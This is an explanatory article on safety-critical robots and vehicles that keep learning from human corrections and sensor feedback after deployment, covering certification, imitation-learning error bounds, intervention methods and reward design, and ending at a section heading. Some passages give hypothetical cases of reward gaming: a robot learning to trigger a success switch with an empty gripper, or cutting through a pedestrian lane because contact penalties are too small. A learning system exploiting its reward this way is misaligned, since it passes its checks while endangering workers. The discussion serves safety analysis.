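# Learning from human examples and environment feedback during operation in safety-critical autonomous systems

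## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Engineers usually gather data, then train and test a machine learning model before the product goes into use. A system that learns in operation keeps changing its behaviour after that point, using data gathered in service. Engineers can build robots, road vehicles and aircraft systems this way. The data come from people who show the machine how to do a job or correct it, and from the machine's own sensors, which register the results of its actions. This design is unremarkable in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it is a problem in a machine that can injure someone, because the authorities and assessors who approve such machines normally approve one particular version.

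### A factory robot and its teachers

Suppose a hypothetical robot with a wheeled base and one arm works in an ordinary machine shop. It picks a metal blank from a rack, drives along an aisle where people also walk, sets the blank in the clamp of a milling machine and presses start. Cameras on its mast and wrist supply images. A laser scanner near the floor measures the distance to legs, pallets and walls. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's posture, and one in the wrist measures force.

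A robot's policy is the rule that turns these readings into movement. In current research it is usually a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes a trial with up to 96 robots, writes the policy as π_θ(A | o, g). The network with parameters θ takes an observation o (camera images and joint readings) and a written instruction g, and produces a short run of actions A. For such a robot, learning means changing θ or the numbers in a companion model, such as one that predicts braking distance on an oily floor. The arm, wiring and program code stay the same, so the change is not visible from the outside.

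Workers in the shop can teach the robot by demonstration. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, stored as pairs of situation and action, such as what the cameras showed and how the person moved the arm. MIT's *New tool gives anyone the ability to train a robot* lists three ways to give one: steering the robot by remote control, pushing its arm through the motions, or doing the job by hand while the robot's sensors record it.

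An intervention happens later, while the robot is working. A worker notices the blank tilting as it nears the clamp, takes over the controls, straightens the blank and hands control back. This prevents a jam and provides training data from a situation the policy handles badly, which a clean demonstration on the first day may not have included.

Environment feedback needs no teacher, because it consists of what the robot's sensors detect when it acts: a spike of force when the blank hits the edge of the clamp, a wheel that slips, a switch that closes when the part sits flat. A reward condenses this feedback into a number that scores the outcome, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase it. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about the simplest reward possible, 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A designer could compute the same reward for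 the loading robot from the clamp switch. A successful attempt would score 1 whether the arm had passed a metre from a colleague or brushed her sleeve, so a reward of this kind includes no information about safety unless someone builds it in. Learning from reward also requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known.

Human examples and environment feedback can overlap. In the 96-robot trial, the policy learned to copy actions from the robots' own successful runs, but human operators labeled each run a success or a failure and reset the workspace afterwards. Their label scored the outcome without supplying a better action, so it counts here as part of a reward rather than as a demonstration.

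### What an approval is about

Before the robot drives among people, someone has to accept that it is safe enough. Certification is formal approval by an authority or assessor that a system meets stated safety requirements. It often relies on an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the loading robot, the top claim might be that it will not strike a person hard enough to injure them. Narrower claims would support it: the scanner detects a leg at three metres, the brakes stop the base within two metres, and the arm's force stays below a limit. Test records would support each of these. The argument holds only for the robot's operating conditions, which here are this hall, these aisles, a dry floor and blanks up to a certain weight.

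Waymo, the American operator of driverless taxis, maintains a "safety case". *safe to deploy* (2025) explains that Waymo uses it to document and test whether the company's safety framework does its job credibly. Waymo judges readiness from predictions before it deploys, then checks those predictions against data from the road. This kind of argument assumes that the system on the road is the same one the predictions were made about.

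### Learned AI and learning AI

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, separates "learned" from "learning" AI in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. A learned system does not change during operation. Engineers train it beforehand, and that specific version goes through safety assurance before anyone uses it. The FAA defines safety assurance as all the work and documents needed to justify the judgement that the risks are acceptable. A learning system contains the learning mechanism and keeps changing in the field. Nobody can qualify every version of such a system, so the FAA concludes that assurance would have to address the learning itself, a task it regards as a matter for research.

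In the FAA's scheme, a "learned" system can still change after deployment. A manufacturer may record data in service, train the system further and send out an update, and the system remains a learned one as long as each new version passes through safety assurance. This assurance work limits how often updates can go out. The roadmap describes the underlying question as whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in the operating environment.

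Many engineers describe learned and learning systems as using offline and online learning, respectively. The FAA avoids those terms because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the Internet. The worry is reasonable, because a loading robot with no network connection could be a learning system, while one that downloads a tested update every month is a learned system.

The term "online learning" also needs care for a reason the roadmap leaves out. In learning theory, it has long had a technical meaning that does not require a machine in service. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) contrasts it with batch learning, where the whole training set is available in advance. In online learning, data arrive one after another and the learner updates its predictor at every step. In the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the algorithm first predicts, then receives feedback, then updates. Performance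 is usually measured by regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and the loss of the best single predictor chosen in hindsight. A program on an office computer that learns from last year's machine logs line by line is doing online learning in this sense, even though it cannot hurt anyone.

Theorems about online prediction do not carry over to the loading robot without further work. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out, a learner in online prediction observes the outcome whatever it predicted, so it never has to choose between predicting well and gathering information. For example, a forecaster who predicts sunshine still sees whether it rains. The robot gets data only about the grip it tries, so it has to try another grip to get data about it, even if someone is standing nearby. Regret is also summed over the whole run,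 so a small total can still include one very bad outcome.

### Three tempos of change

Deployed systems fall roughly into three groups by how quickly they change. A frozen system keeps the policy it was deployed with. Under retrain-and-release, engineers pool the records from deployed machines, retrain the policy centrally, test it, and release a new version. Systems that learn during operation change fastest. For example, five minutes after a worker corrects the loading robot, it is moving according to altered parameters. The FAA's category of learned systems covers frozen systems and also retrain-and-release, provided that each new version is tested.

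A robot can be taught by human example and still not learn during operation. King (2026), writing on the European Commission's research website, describes the Czech company RoboTwin, whose handheld devices capture a worker's movements as they do a job once and whose software turns those movements into a program for an industrial robot. Unless that program keeps adjusting itself afterwards, it is as fixed as one written by a programmer.

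Waymo's driverless taxis fall under retrain-and-release, by the company's own account. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle that starts when a program called the Critic flags poor driving in records from the fleet. Waymo then generates better alternatives for the same events and uses them as training data. It tests the retrained driving software in simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes, and releases it on the road only after confirming the absence of unreasonable risk under its safety framework. Waymo also trains by reward and penalty in simulation, where mistakes can't cause real collisions. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same sequence.

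Waymo's maps change faster than its driving policy. The company writes in the 2026 post that its maps are continuously updated and that its cars treat the map as one more input alongside the sensors. A new map can change what a car does at a junction while the driving policy stays the same, so a system with fixed parameters can still behave differently from week to week. Both posts are the company's description of its own process, and neither gives the interval between releases, but nothing in them suggests that a car changes its own driving policy on the road.

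Two robot experiments from 2026 come closer to systems that change while they work. Wang and colleagues ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, such as restocking groceries and making tea. The robots sent their records, including occasional human interventions, to a central learner, which updated one shared policy and periodically sent it back to them. In the 96-robot trial, training also continued while the robots collected data, and different robots could be running different versions of the policy at the same time. Both experiments trained centrally, as Waymo does, but as published, they sent updates straight back to the working fleet. By the FAA's criterion, that probably makes these learning systems, regardless of where the training happens. In both experiments, however, operators scored every attempt and reset the scene, which they would not do in normal operation.

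The commercial claim closest to the loading robot comes from Reimagine Robotics, which former leaders of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team founded in 2025. Its August 2026 launch announcement claims that workers can show its robots a task, watch them attempt it and correct them on the spot, without a specialist programmer (Reimagine Robotics, 2026). The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) relays accounts of two deployments. At a maker of plastic parts, the robots tend 3D printers overnight, removing print beds, working latches and pressing controls, and the customer's own staff added washing, curing and drying to the robots' tasks. At the other site, three robots take apart used hard drives so that materials can be recovered, and the company says the time to prototype and test a new behaviour there fell from about a day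 to about ten minutes.

It is unclear how much of this is learning in operation, because The Robot Report's article does not explain what a correction changes. A correction might edit a stored sequence of movements, like those RoboTwin's software writes, send a recording to a central computer that retrains the policy within minutes, or alter the parameters on the robot itself. The article also does not make clear who tests a new behaviour during those ten minutes, or whether they test for anything beyond whether it works. The announcement is decent evidence that customers want robots their own workers can teach, but it is weak evidence about how fast the policies change and no evidence about safety.

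### Why anyone wants it

The case for learning during operation starts with the limits of any training set. Wang and colleagues argue that deployed robots keep encountering new objects, layouts, preferences and rare failures that no fixed collection of demonstrations covers. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training or test data. The loading robot might encounter a customer's new casting with a lip where the old one was flat, a second factory with a glossier floor that interferes with its cameras, or rubber finger pads that have worn smooth in use, a change no engineer could have recorded before the robot shipped.

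Small chances of failure add up over a long job. If loading takes ten steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 82% of the time. More demonstrations help, but each one occupies the robot, the parts and the fixtures while an operator guides the arm. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) reports on a trial at BMW in which a robot whose model was already trained on industrial video received two hours of guided demonstrations in placing foam covers. It then completed the final stage of the task in 31 of 40 attempts, so it would still need someone beside it.

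Experience from service can close much of that gap. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent with training data from 96 robots, over 120 test runs on two robots that had supplied none of it. Wang and colleagues reached an average of 95 per cent over their eight tasks, typically after only a few hours of real-world practice. These are task completion rates, so a run can count as a success even if the robot frightens people nearby.

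They also measure the value of the experience, not the value of applying it immediately. A factory could collect the same records, retrain a learned system on them over a month, test the result, and get most of the same improvement. Wang and colleagues object that the collect, train and deploy cycle adapts too slowly, but whether that matters depends on how long the problem lasts. A glossy floor will still be there next year, so a monthly release is probably soon enough. A shop that makes one casting for three days and never again gets no benefit from a correction that arrives in next month's update.

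## Learning from human demonstrations and corrections

Applying a correction within minutes helps only if the robot learns the right thing from it. Whether it does depends on the method that turns human examples into a policy and on the person giving the examples.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest such method. Suppose a worker steers the loading robot by remote control through fifty loads. The recording contains thousands of situation-action pairs (s, a). Behaviour cloning treats this as an ordinary prediction problem: given s, predict a. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss over all N pairs as small as possible, for instance

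L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

The term inside the sum is the squared distance between the movement the policy would make and the one the worker made. If the action is a choice between a few options, such as opening or closing the gripper, a simpler loss is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one. Neither loss measures whether the blank ended up in the clamp or whether someone was standing nearby.

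### Why small errors compound

All the pairs come from situations that the worker reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the robot's own actions determine what it sees next, so it soon meets situations outside the recording. If the gripper arrives 5 mm too far left, the wrist camera shows a view that isn't in the recording if the worker never missed by 5 mm. The policy is less reliable there, so the next error is likely to be larger.

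The size of the effect follows from a short argument. Let a job take T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π, and π* is the teacher's policy. Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the situations the teacher visits. Until its first error, the robot is in situations the teacher would also have reached, so its chance of making any error during the run is at most Tε. After that, nothing is known about its behaviour, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T. Multiplying the two gives

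J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the robot has at most a 10% chance of leaving the worker's path, and a departure adds a penalty of at most 100, so the bound on the extra penalty is 10. Ross and colleagues note that on some tasks the penalty does grow with the square of T.

The bound improves if the policy agrees with the teacher in the situations that the robot itself reaches. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement there. Compare a run in which the teacher takes over after step t with one in which the teacher takes over a step later. The runs differ only in that extra step, where the robot picks a different action with an average probability of ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Adding up all T comparisons gives

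J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.1 instead of 10. This comparison is too favorable to the second method because it assumes the same ε in both cases, and errors are harder to keep rare in the situations the robot gets itself into than in the teacher's more orderly ones. DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues built on this idea, also has a constant term in its guarantee and needs more training rounds as uT grows.

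The recovery factor u matters most for safety. If a worker can straighten a tilted blank in three steps, u is about 3 and the bound is 0.3. If the blank falls somewhere nobody can reach during the run, u is close to 100 and the bound is 10 again. No later action can undo an injury either, so the guarantee is weakest for the most harmful errors.

### Whether the teacher has to stay involved

The quadratic bound was long a standard argument for keeping a person in the loop during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weaken that argument considerably. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. They study how many demonstrations, n, the robot needs, and analyse whole runs instead of single steps. Under their conditions, the imitator's expected total reward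 falls short of the teacher's by at most order R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the job, T, affects this bound only through R. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T, which researchers had previously established only for interactive methods. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse relative to its teacher.

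These conditions are hard to meet in a machine shop. One of the candidate policies must match the teacher exactly, and the teacher must always act the same way in the same situation. A worker who listens to the milling machine before opening the clamp breaks the first condition, because the robot cannot reproduce that choice from its camera images. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic scaling can be unavoidable when the teacher's actions vary. They also accept that interaction probably helps in practice for reasons current theory is too coarse to capture.

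Continuous movement raises another difficulty, because a policy can match a choice between "open" and "close" exactly but will nearly always get a joint angle slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study smooth, deterministic policies that imitate smooth, deterministic teachers in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Even there, they construct tasks on which the error in use exceeds the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grew by 5% a step would be about 130 times larger after 100 steps. The demonstrations in these tasks fit two possible physical systems, and a policy that imitates the teacher closely enough will destabilise one of them. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns from ordinary demonstrations alone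 can rule out this growth.

Common engineering practices can limit this growth in errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before observing again, prevents exponential error growth when the underlying system is stable. They argue that many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller already holds the arm to its commanded position. For systems that don't meet it, they add random noise to the teacher's movements during recording so that the data include recoveries from small deviations. They conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require returning to the teacher repeatedly.

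Both remedies would need care around people. If the loading robot issued ten commands a second, executing them in chunks of eight could delay its response to a hand in its path by up to 0.8 seconds. Adding noise would deliberately jolt an arm that a worker may be holding. Neither remedy gives the robot examples of situations that never arose near the teacher's path, such as a casting with a new lip. So although the theory weakens the case for constant supervision during training, corrections in service still add information that the first demonstrations lack.

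### Who decides when the teacher steps in

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects that information in rounds:

1. The worker demonstrates the job, and engineers train a first policy by cloning.
2. The robot runs this policy and records the situations it reaches.
3. The worker labels each recorded situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add the labels to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole set, and return to step 2.

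In early rounds, Ross and colleagues can let the teacher's action override the robot's at random steps, with a probability that shrinks over time. After the last round, they keep the policy that scores best in validation. They tested the method in two video games, a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., so crashes could not injure anyone.

DAgger requires a person to label the correct action in every situation without being in control of the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people do this badly. A driver normally feels the car respond to the wheel. If the car ignores the wheel, or obeys it only at random moments, the driver experiences something like a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect. This makes the labels worse while a partly trained policy is driving the car.

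Kelly and colleagues propose human-gated takeover as an alternative. The policy runs until the person thinks it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy, and only this recovery is added to the training data. They tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars to avoid, starting with 10,000 recorded actions and adding at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the policy learned faster than with DAgger or behavioral cloning, as measured by collisions and road departures, and DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. They also tested it on a real car, but the obstacles were simulated, and a safety driver watched throughout while a second person made the corrections.

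That arrangement needed two attentive people for one car. HG-DAgger relies on the teacher to watch continuously, recognise danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that it does not suit settings where the expert cannot do this quickly. It is therefore unsuitable when the teacher is a worker who is also running two other machines.

Robot-gated methods let the person look away until the robot asks for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) bases the request on estimates of novelty and risk. It estimates novelty by training several policies on different samples of the data and measuring how much their proposed actions disagree. Risk is 1 minus the chance of completing the task from the current situation, which a separate model estimates. The supervisor states how often they are willing to be interrupted, and the software sets the thresholds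 for novelty and risk to match. In a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task, robot performance was 80% higher and performance on the human task was 58% higher than with the next best method.

The person no longer has to watch but must be available, and the robot must detect when it needs help. How well it does this depends partly on the warning signal. In tests reported in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a trained predictor of uncertainty gave a better balance between task success and requests for help than the spread of the policy's own action predictions. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) offers the likely explanation that the spread within a single policy mostly reflects variation in the data, such as two equally good ways to grip a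 part, and is a poor measure of whether the policy lacks knowledge.

A recent system from the Technical University of Munich is also robot-gated. According to the university press release *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, 2026), the robot assesses whether it can do the task, stops if it is unsure, and waits for someone to help. Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig's team then retrains it on those cases, which Römer says can cut the amount of training by up to 20%. New skills go into separate modules called adapters to protect against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills when it trains on new data.

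The release also claims that the robot can keep learning without putting people at risk, but shorter training time is not evidence of that. A policy can be confident even when it is wrong. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate covers only task failure, so a robot that is certain to seat the blank would be rated low-risk even if its elbow was about to hit someone. Stopping can also be hazardous, for example if the base blocks an escape route.

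### Inferring the goal instead of copying the action

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to find a reward function under which the teacher's behaviour would be the best choice, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. This is useful because a goal may carry over to places where the recorded movements would not. For example, a robot that learned to keep away from people could do so in an aisle it had never seen.

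However, one set of examples fits many goals. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Less trivial alternatives cause more trouble in practice. Suppose the worker always steers the base along the left side of the aisle. They might want to stay away from the pedestrians on the right, avoid a patch of oil, or take the shortest route to the rack. All three goals predict the recorded path, but they no longer all predict the same path when the pedestrians walk on the left. More demonstrations in the same hall will not show which goal the worker has unless they include a case where the goals predict different behaviour. Simchowitz and colleagues add that their exponential lower bound also applies to inferring a reward, unless the learner can also interact with the environment.

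### Errors that come from the teacher

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) examine what happens when a supervisor intervenes late. If a person takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to swerve at the last moment but not to stay on the path. They trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated humanoid using three datasets of equal size. Its average reward was 4,165 with prompt interventions, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. The supervisor was a computer program because the humanoid is too hard for a person to control.

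In simulated driving tests by Zhu and colleagues, human supervisors sometimes took over too late. Some reacted slowly, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers asked supervisors to grade each takeover afterwards on a four-point scale, from a minor slip to a crash already under way, and used the grades to estimate which earlier actions had caused the trouble. On a simulated highway, 34% of runs with their method ended in a collision or a departure from the road, compared with 85% with HG-DAgger, though the car drove slightly slower. In a separate test that replaced the supervisors' grades with rough default values, the rate was 58%. The improvement therefore depends partly on supervisors honestly reporting how late they were.

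People may also watch for the wrong thing. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. Participants tended to take over when progress had stalled for a while, and the quality of the robot's latest action predicted takeovers poorly. If factory workers behave the same way, they may not correct a robot that moves briskly towards its target but passes too close to a colleague. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment had no bystanders, but the lack of a correction is only weak evidence that a movement was safe.

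The corrections were worse than the same study's ordinary demonstrations and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually adopted, such as gripping an object from the other side. Such differences can harm a policy trained to minimize the squared distance between its actions and the human's. If one worker steers left of a pillar and another steers right, the average of the two actions points at the pillar. Policies that can represent several distinct options avoid this averaging, but they still have to stick to one option during a run.

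Operators' experience also affects when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped moving, while experienced operators gave the robot more time and stepped in when they saw inefficiency or failure. One experienced participant suspected afterwards that the robot would have corrected itself. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that even a single teacher is inconsistent, because people act on what they remember as well as on what is in front of them. A shift change at the factory could therefore alter what the robot learns even if the job stays the same.

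*ROVE* (2026), from the Chinese company XPENG, is the most direct test of poor corrections on a physical robot. A humanoid with dexterous hands erased a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. A supervisor paused the policy when they saw a failure coming. An operator in a motion-capture suit and VR headset then matched the robot's posture as closely as possible and took over, while a filter smoothed out sudden jumps in the joints. Even skilled operators often began by hesitating or pulling the hand back. When the team used HG-DAgger to train on all these corrections as if they were expert examples, the policy learned to hesitate and did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone.

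XPENG's remedy divides each run into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment period and the recovery. A second model uses these records to estimate how much each action advances the task, and the policy is trained to favour high-scoring actions. These estimates serve as a reward, so the method is no longer pure imitation. Over three rounds of operation and correction, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task.

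These percentages come from only 20 trials per policy on the whiteboard and 30 with the toaster, so successes rose from 9 to 16 and from 17 to 26. The improvements are fairly persuasive because they appear in both tasks. In a finer comparison from the same work, marking the recovery as starting at takeover, instead of after the adjustment period, reduced success from 65% to 50% with other settings equal. That is a drop from 13 successes to 10, which could easily be chance.

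ROVE's reward also subtracts a point for almost every step, so it favours quick completion. This makes sense for removing hesitation at a whiteboard, but near people a pause can be deliberate. If a worker stops the arm until a colleague has walked past, the recording looks much like one of an operator who is unsure what to do, and a learner rewarded for speed could discard the most careful part of the demonstration.

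Bad habits present the opposite problem because they don't look like errors. An experienced worker may cut the corner of a pedestrian aisle every time, smoothly and quickly, and a robot that clones that path perfectly has zero training loss. In both bounds above, the teacher's own cost J(π*) stays on the right-hand side however small ε becomes, and Foster and colleagues state that their analysis does not assume an optimal teacher. A guarantee of good imitation therefore means only that the robot will be, on average, nearly as safe as the person it copied. Someone has to review the demonstrations against the site's safety rules, because the training loss does not show violations.

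### Teaching beside a moving machine

The teacher can also get hurt. Teachers who push a robot arm through a motion have to stand within its reach with a hand on it. Correcting the arm during operation can be more dangerous, because an unfinished policy controls its movement until the teacher takes over, and the teacher is nearby because they expect the policy to fail.

Industrial robots have long had a manual reduced-speed mode to protect people who program them at close range. ISO 10218 (current edition 2025), the international safety standard for industrial robots, provides for this mode. The tool moves at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while the person holds an enabling switch in its middle position. Letting go or clenching the hand stops the arm. If a worker takes half a second to react, the tool travels about 12 cm at this speed before it begins to stop, compared with 75 cm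 at 1.5 metres per second.

This mode is well suited to recording demonstrations, since the person commands every movement. It is less suited to correcting a robot in service, because some mistakes that a machine-loading robot makes at production speed, such as letting a heavy blank swing in the gripper, may never appear at 250 mm per second. The safety measure can therefore cause a distribution shift between the data from slow teaching and the situations in which the robot needs help.

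Teaching by remote control from outside the robot's reach removes most of the danger and allows full speed, but the operator can no longer feel the part against the clamp. The XPENG team lists missing force and touch feedback among the reasons its operators' corrections were poor, so a factory that moves its operators to a safe distance should expect to spend more effort sorting good corrections from bad ones.

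## Learning from sensed outcomes, and the risk of trial and error

An operator who teaches from a safe distance cannot feel the blank touch the clamp, but the force sensor in the robot's wrist detects the contact. Such sensor readings can serve two purposes. In reinforcement learning, they are used to score the robot's actions, so that it makes movements that seat the blank more often and movements that end in a jam less often. In adaptive control and learned dynamics models, they help estimate how the machine and its surroundings behave, such as how far the base slides on an oily floor, and a controller uses the estimate to choose actions.

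### Scoring actions

The clamp switch closes only at the end of a load, so the robot gets no reward for the dozens of movements that made this possible. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, passes credit back to them. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s, meaning the total reward the robot can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for slightly less. After every action, the learner corrects the estimate:

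Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, reduces the value of later rewards.

Suppose the robot turns the blank a few degrees in front of the clamp, and the current estimate for that movement is 0.40. The switch has not closed, so r = 0. But the blank now lines up, and the best next action has a value of 0.90. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, which is 0.491 above the old estimate. The new estimate is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.491, about 0.449. Over many attempts, value spreads back from the switch to the rack where the robot picked up the blank. A table cannot hold values for every camera image, so a neural network estimates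 them, and the learner trains the policy to choose actions with high values.

The increase of 0.049 relies on another estimate rather than a measured result. If 0.90 is too high, the error spreads backwards just as credit does, and taking the maximum makes this worse because it tends to pick values that are too high. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, report that wrong value estimates made the policy keep moving a real arm away from its target. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, take the common precaution of training several value estimates and using the lowest one for the next situation.

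The discount also penalises waiting. At ten decisions a second, a three-second pause multiplies the value of the eventual reward by 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so a robot that stops for a passing colleague loses about a quarter of its expected reward. If the reward doesn't depend on how close she was, the update makes the robot more likely to carry on instead of stopping.

### Where the reward comes from

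On a real machine, someone has to decide what counts as success and how to detect it. The simplest detector is a sensor such as the clamp switch, but the switch may also close when an empty gripper presses on it or a metal chip lodges against it. Each closure scores 1, so if pressing the switch with an empty gripper is easier than seating a blank, the robot will learn to press the switch. Research teams often avoid this by having a person judge each attempt, as Liu and colleagues did. Human judging is slow, but it is hard for the robot to exploit by accident.

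A person with a reward button can give more flexible feedback than a switch, because they can reward a careful approach as well as a finished load. However, people react late. If a worker presses the button one second after a good movement, a robot that makes ten decisions a second has already made ten more, and a simple learner will credit the last of those ten. The worker may also reward something that looks good from where they are standing, such as a blank that seems flat but may not be.

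A designer can use force readings to penalize contact, for example by subtracting a point whenever the wrist sensor registers more than 40 N. But the wrist sensor may not register contact at the elbow, so the robot could push someone aside with its elbow and receive no penalty. Even with a sensor that covers the whole arm, the designer must decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose a shortcut through the pedestrian lane raises the chance of finishing a load on time from 90% to 95%, and the chance of touching someone from zero to 2%. With one point for success and a one-point penalty for contact, the expected score rises from 0.90 to 0.93, so the robot learns to take the shortcut. The penalty would have to exceed 2.5 points to reverse this. The designer can calculate that threshold only from probabilities that nobody knows before the robot has tried the shortcut.

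Yin and colleagues had an operator press a foot pedal to take control of a robot hand, and they trained a model to predict when the next takeover would happen. They deliberately kept takeovers out of the reward and instead applied the predicted chance of one as a separate penalty when training the policy. They argue that the prediction describes the operator's behaviour, not how bad an outcome is for the task, and that if it were part of the reward, the value update would spread the operator's habits through all the value estimates.

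### Estimating how the machine behaves

Adaptive control, which engineers developed largely for aircraft, adjusts numbers in a controller, or in the model it uses, while the machine runs. Suppose the loading robot's controller assumes that its brakes can slow the base at â = 3.0 m/s². On an oily patch, the wheel sensors measure only 2.0 m/s². A simple adaptive rule moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards each measurement, so â becomes 3.0 + 0.2 × (2.0 − 3.0) = 2.8 m/s². The rule uses no reward, and it changes the robot's prediction of its own braking but not its goal.

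The prediction matters for safety because stopping distance is v²/(2a). At 1.5 m/s, the predicted stopping distance is 0.38 m before the update and 0.40 m after it, but the true distance on the oil is 0.56 m. The estimate needs several more hard stops to become accurate. A faster update rule would need fewer stops but would also react to every noisy reading.

The estimate also improves only if the robot does something whose result depends on the unknown number. A robot that always brakes gently never reaches the limit of its grip, so its records fit a dry floor and an oily one equally well. To learn the difference, it has to move in ways that reveal its parameters, which control engineers call excitation. Here that means braking hard on a floor that may be slippery. Adaptive control therefore needs a form of exploration too, although usually a milder one than reinforcement learning.

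Because â has a physical meaning, engineers can decide in advance that it must stay between 1.5 and 3.5 m/s² and design the robot's speed limits for the worst value, at which the robot needs 0.75 m to stop. The parameters of a policy network have no comparable range that a person can check. A controller that adjusts only â in service still probably counts as a learning system under the FAA's criterion, because it adapts in its operating environment.

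Learned dynamics models extend the idea from a few numbers to a whole function. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write the next state of a machine as

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ)

where x is the state (such as positions and speeds), u is the control action, h is the part engineers know from physics, and g is the unknown error in that model. The machine learns g from its own movements. It can then predict the result of an action without trying it, which is the main safety attraction of a model. The predictions are trustworthy only near the data, so a useful model also has to estimate its own uncertainty. Yin and colleagues do this by training several dynamics models and measuring how far their predictions differ.

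### Harm that has not happened yet

Harm can affect what a robot learns from outcomes only if the harm occurs or someone has modelled it. If the reward depends only on the finished load, the robot learns nothing about the danger from 1,000 close passes without contact. The first collision would provide the missing information, but the harm would be unacceptable.

A long record without collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the robot completes 10,000 independent loads without a collision, the upper limit on its collision rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 in 10,000. At 500 loads a day, that rate would mean about one collision a week. The record also applies only to the policy that produced it, and a learning robot changes its policy during those loads.

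Simulation lets collisions happen without hurting anyone, but the simulated machine has to match the real one in the respect that causes harm. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) describes a mismatch in robotic grippers that held a component by its handles. In simulation, limiting their horizontal movement to 2 cm kept the force below 30 N. But the simulator had left out a coupler in the gripper, so a policy that performed well there could still apply too much force on the real machine. The team could compensate because they had found the missing part. They reduced the limit to 1.5 cm and then to 1 cm, trained for another 200,000 steps, and reported that this prevented damage. A simulation of the factory that leaves out people stepping from behind pallets has the same kind of flaw, but comparing the simulated gripper with the real one would not reveal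 it.

Near misses are a third source of information. Operators usually take over before something goes wrong, so the model that Yin and colleagues trained on takeovers can warn of a failure that has rarely or never happened. But which failures it can warn of depends on the operator's instructions. In their experiments, the operator took over only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, so the model learned nothing about other hazards.

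### Limiting harm inside the learning rule

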